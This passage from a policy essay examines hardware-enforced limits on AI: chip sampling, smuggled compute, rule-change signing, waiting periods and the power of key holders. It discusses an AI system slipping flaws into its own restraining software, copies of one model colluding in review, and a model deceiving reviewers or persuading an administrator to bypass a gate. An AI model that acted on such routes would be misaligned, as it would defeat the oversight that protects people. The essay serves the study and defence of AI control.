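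Chips are harder to test, because nobody can quickly build the same chip in another factory and compare the two bit by bit. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors choose one finished device in 1,000 at random and take it apart. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. The chance would be more than 99.99% for 10,000 devices, which is enough to break the compute rule. It would be only 0.1% for a single device, which could be enough to steal the weights. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also assign devices to customers at random, so that an attacker couldn't choose where a compromised one ended up.

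Sampling can't find a weakness in the design itself, since every device would match the design. To guard against this, rival groups of states could build separate guarantee processors and let the AI chip work only when their outputs agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs.

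### When AI systems design the restraints

The subtitle of Thompson's lecture suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting a statement that it is free of malicious code. This advice fails if the author is an AI system, particularly an earlier version or a copy of the model that the software is meant to restrain. Such an author might also leave a flaw that looks like an honest mistake, and questioning the system about its motives would reveal little.

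Petrie and colleagues imagine AI systems writing the software that verifies claims about chips, while other AI systems use at least as much computing power to look for flaws in it. This would work best if the reviewing systems were independent of the ones writing the software, just as Wheeler's test needs an unrelated compiler. Two models that learned from much of the same data may overlook the same flaws, and two copies of one model might cooperate. Giving the reviewers more computing power would not fix either problem.

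Overseers can rely less on a design's author by accepting only designs that come with machine-checked proofs, as long as the author doesn't also write the specification. They could also use old technology for the smallest gates. In 2010, hobbyists published a working simulation of the 6502, a 1975 processor, based on microscope photographs of the chip. The 6502 has about 3,500 transistors and is powerful enough for a spending counter. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, too many for anyone to inspect this way.

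### Machines outside the scheme

Even a perfect flexHEG has no effect on a chip without one. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, which would be about a tenth of the country's capacity for training AI. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, they would together reach the compute rule's limit in about 20 hours. The smuggled chips are probably scattered across many buildings, but even 1% of them in one place could reach the limit in 83 days.

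Aarne and Petrie would register existing data center chips and retrofit some of them, but they don't expect to find every one. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. The best of these are not dramatically less powerful than data center chips, but recalling the ones already sold would be impractical, and anyone who bought enough for a large training run would be conspicuous. Petrie and colleagues conclude that flexHEGs could govern only the most compute-intensive AI development.

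As training methods improve, developers can build a model of a given ability with fewer operations, eventually few enough to run on uncounted chips. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements help those with the most computing power, who should stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defense. This argument is reasonable where better AI helps defense, as it may in computer security, but it is less reassuring for weapons that have no good defense.

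Imperfect rules can make up for gaps in one another. The example company's model could rent chips in another country, where the company's interlocks wouldn't count their operations. But if a chip costs $2.50 an hour, the daily limit of $10,000 pays for only 167 of them, and they would need almost two years to reach 10^25 operations. The spending rule would no longer make up for the gap in the compute rule if someone lent the model chips for free.

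### Whether judgment has only moved

These dependencies support the general objection that mechanical enforcement moves human judgment rather than removing it. People still have to write the rules, choose the key holders and approve the updates. A model that can fool someone who reviews payments could presumably also fool someone who reviews rules.

Defenders can answer that human judgment is harder to exploit when people use it once, slowly and in public than when they use it on every action. Suppose the model proposes 1,000 bad payments a day and a reviewer approves one in 100,000. The chance that at least one gets through within a year is about 97%. If the key holders instead consider 12 bad rule changes a year and approve one in 100, the chance that at least one gets through is only about 11%, even though they are a thousand times as likely to make a mistake on each decision. The model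 also gets far fewer chances to learn which arguments work.

However, wrongly approving a rule can lose the company more than wrongly approving a single payment, because the rule may let through every payment until someone notices. A waiting period would reduce this danger. If a higher limit took effect only a week after the signatures, and any one key holder could cancel it before then, the company would have a week to discover a deception, whereas Bybit's staff had less than three minutes. Publishing the proposed rule during the wait would let outsiders look for loopholes too.

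The defense is weaker if the rules have to change often. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions of a flexHEG's software might expire after a month so that developers can fix bugs quickly. They add that the intervals may have to shrink if AI development speeds up. A broken signature scheme or a new way to split training runs might need a response within days. Key holders who approve an urgent update every week no longer decide slowly and may come to treat approval as routine. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published on the day of the theft, noted that Bybit's signers believed they were handling routine business.

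Overseers can limit the harm by separating the parts of a rule that change often from those that rarely do. The company could let its key holders move the daily limit between $5,000 and $20,000, but require an engineer to replace a chip by hand for anything higher, so that frequent decisions have small consequences. This suits the spending rule, which could keep the same form for decades. The compute rule would need larger revisions. If training became three times as efficient each year, 10^25 operations two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10^25 today. Proxies for the harm rule would need the most revision, because each new technology brings new ways to do harm.

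The objection is therefore right that judgment remains, but some uses of judgment are harder to exploit than others. Mechanical enforcement has its greatest advantage where a rule can stay the same for years.

### Buying time instead of promising containment

Tegmark and Omohundro hope for guarantees that no intelligence could overcome. Vermeer and Heitzenrater aim lower because they doubt that perfect containment is possible. They hypothesize that barriers based on mathematics and physics could slow down a superintelligent attacker, force it to use more resources and make it easier to detect. In their example, two people exchange messages while an AI system tries to read them. As the system's assumed abilities grow, the pair take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, adopt post-quantum encryption and finally use a one-time pad.

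Safes are rated by how long they resist attack. The American TL-30 rating, for example, means that a safe withstood experts with ordinary tools for 30 minutes. A shop can compare that figure with the time the police need to arrive. Nobody knows how long a gate would withstand a superintelligent model, because nobody has tested one against the other. A delay also helps only if somebody notices the attack, understands it and can stop it, which requires the human judgment that the gate was supposed to replace.

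Overseers can be likely to detect an attack even if they have only a small chance of noticing each step. If an attack takes five steps and they have an independent 20% chance of noticing each, they will notice the attack 67% of the time. A capable model would look for a route with fewer steps, so overseers should pay most attention to the shortest routes, such as persuading a single administrator who can bypass the gate.

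*Option control* describes a much more pessimistic hypothesis, that only another superintelligent agent could stop one from gaining decisive power. If this is true, delay would help only if the overseers could use the time to build a trustworthy system of similar ability. The question is unsettled because no such agent exists to test. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's goal has the practical advantage of giving engineers a reason to fix the weakest layer even when they can't prove that the whole system will hold.

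### Power over the rules

Mechanisms that protect against a model can also give the people who control them power over others. Three of the company's five key holders could sign a rule that let the model work for their private benefit, and the gate would enforce it. Kellerman argues that letting American authorities track AI chips and switch them off would transfer enormous power to the United States. He compares this to the F-35 fighter jet. The United States could withhold the American parts, software updates and intelligence data that the jet's foreign buyers depend on, even though the rumored secret off switch does not exist.

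Mechanical enforcement could make such power last unusually long. A state can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, but a chip that accepts only rules signed by certain approvers will keep enforcing them even if voters or a court in its owner's country reject them. Manufacturers would build the approvers' public keys into each chip, so states that joined later might have no say over those chips. This power would fade as the chips became obsolete, unless the same approvers also controlled the supply of new ones.

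The rightful key holders can misuse a chip's official off switch even if the design is public, but sharing the keys among several states makes this harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could accept a license from any one of several major states, so it would stop working only if all of them refused. But this would also protect a dangerous project if one of those states were friendly to it.

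A veto over rule changes has a similar drawback. A state that secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign the update that would repair the flaw, while everyone else remained bound. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might lead major states to reject enforced rules. They consider agreements less risky when chips only verify claims, because the owner can refuse to provide a proof and no one gains a new way to shut down the chips.

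The remaining safeguard is to limit what the rules may cover. Aarne and Petrie would put enforcement only in specialized AI chips, never in personal devices. The fallback that would keep small groups of chips working, which they compare to a bill of rights, would be hard to build into early versions. They would also like to forbid future rules that favor particular states, but they know of no precise test for this, so people would have to judge each new rule by its likely effects.
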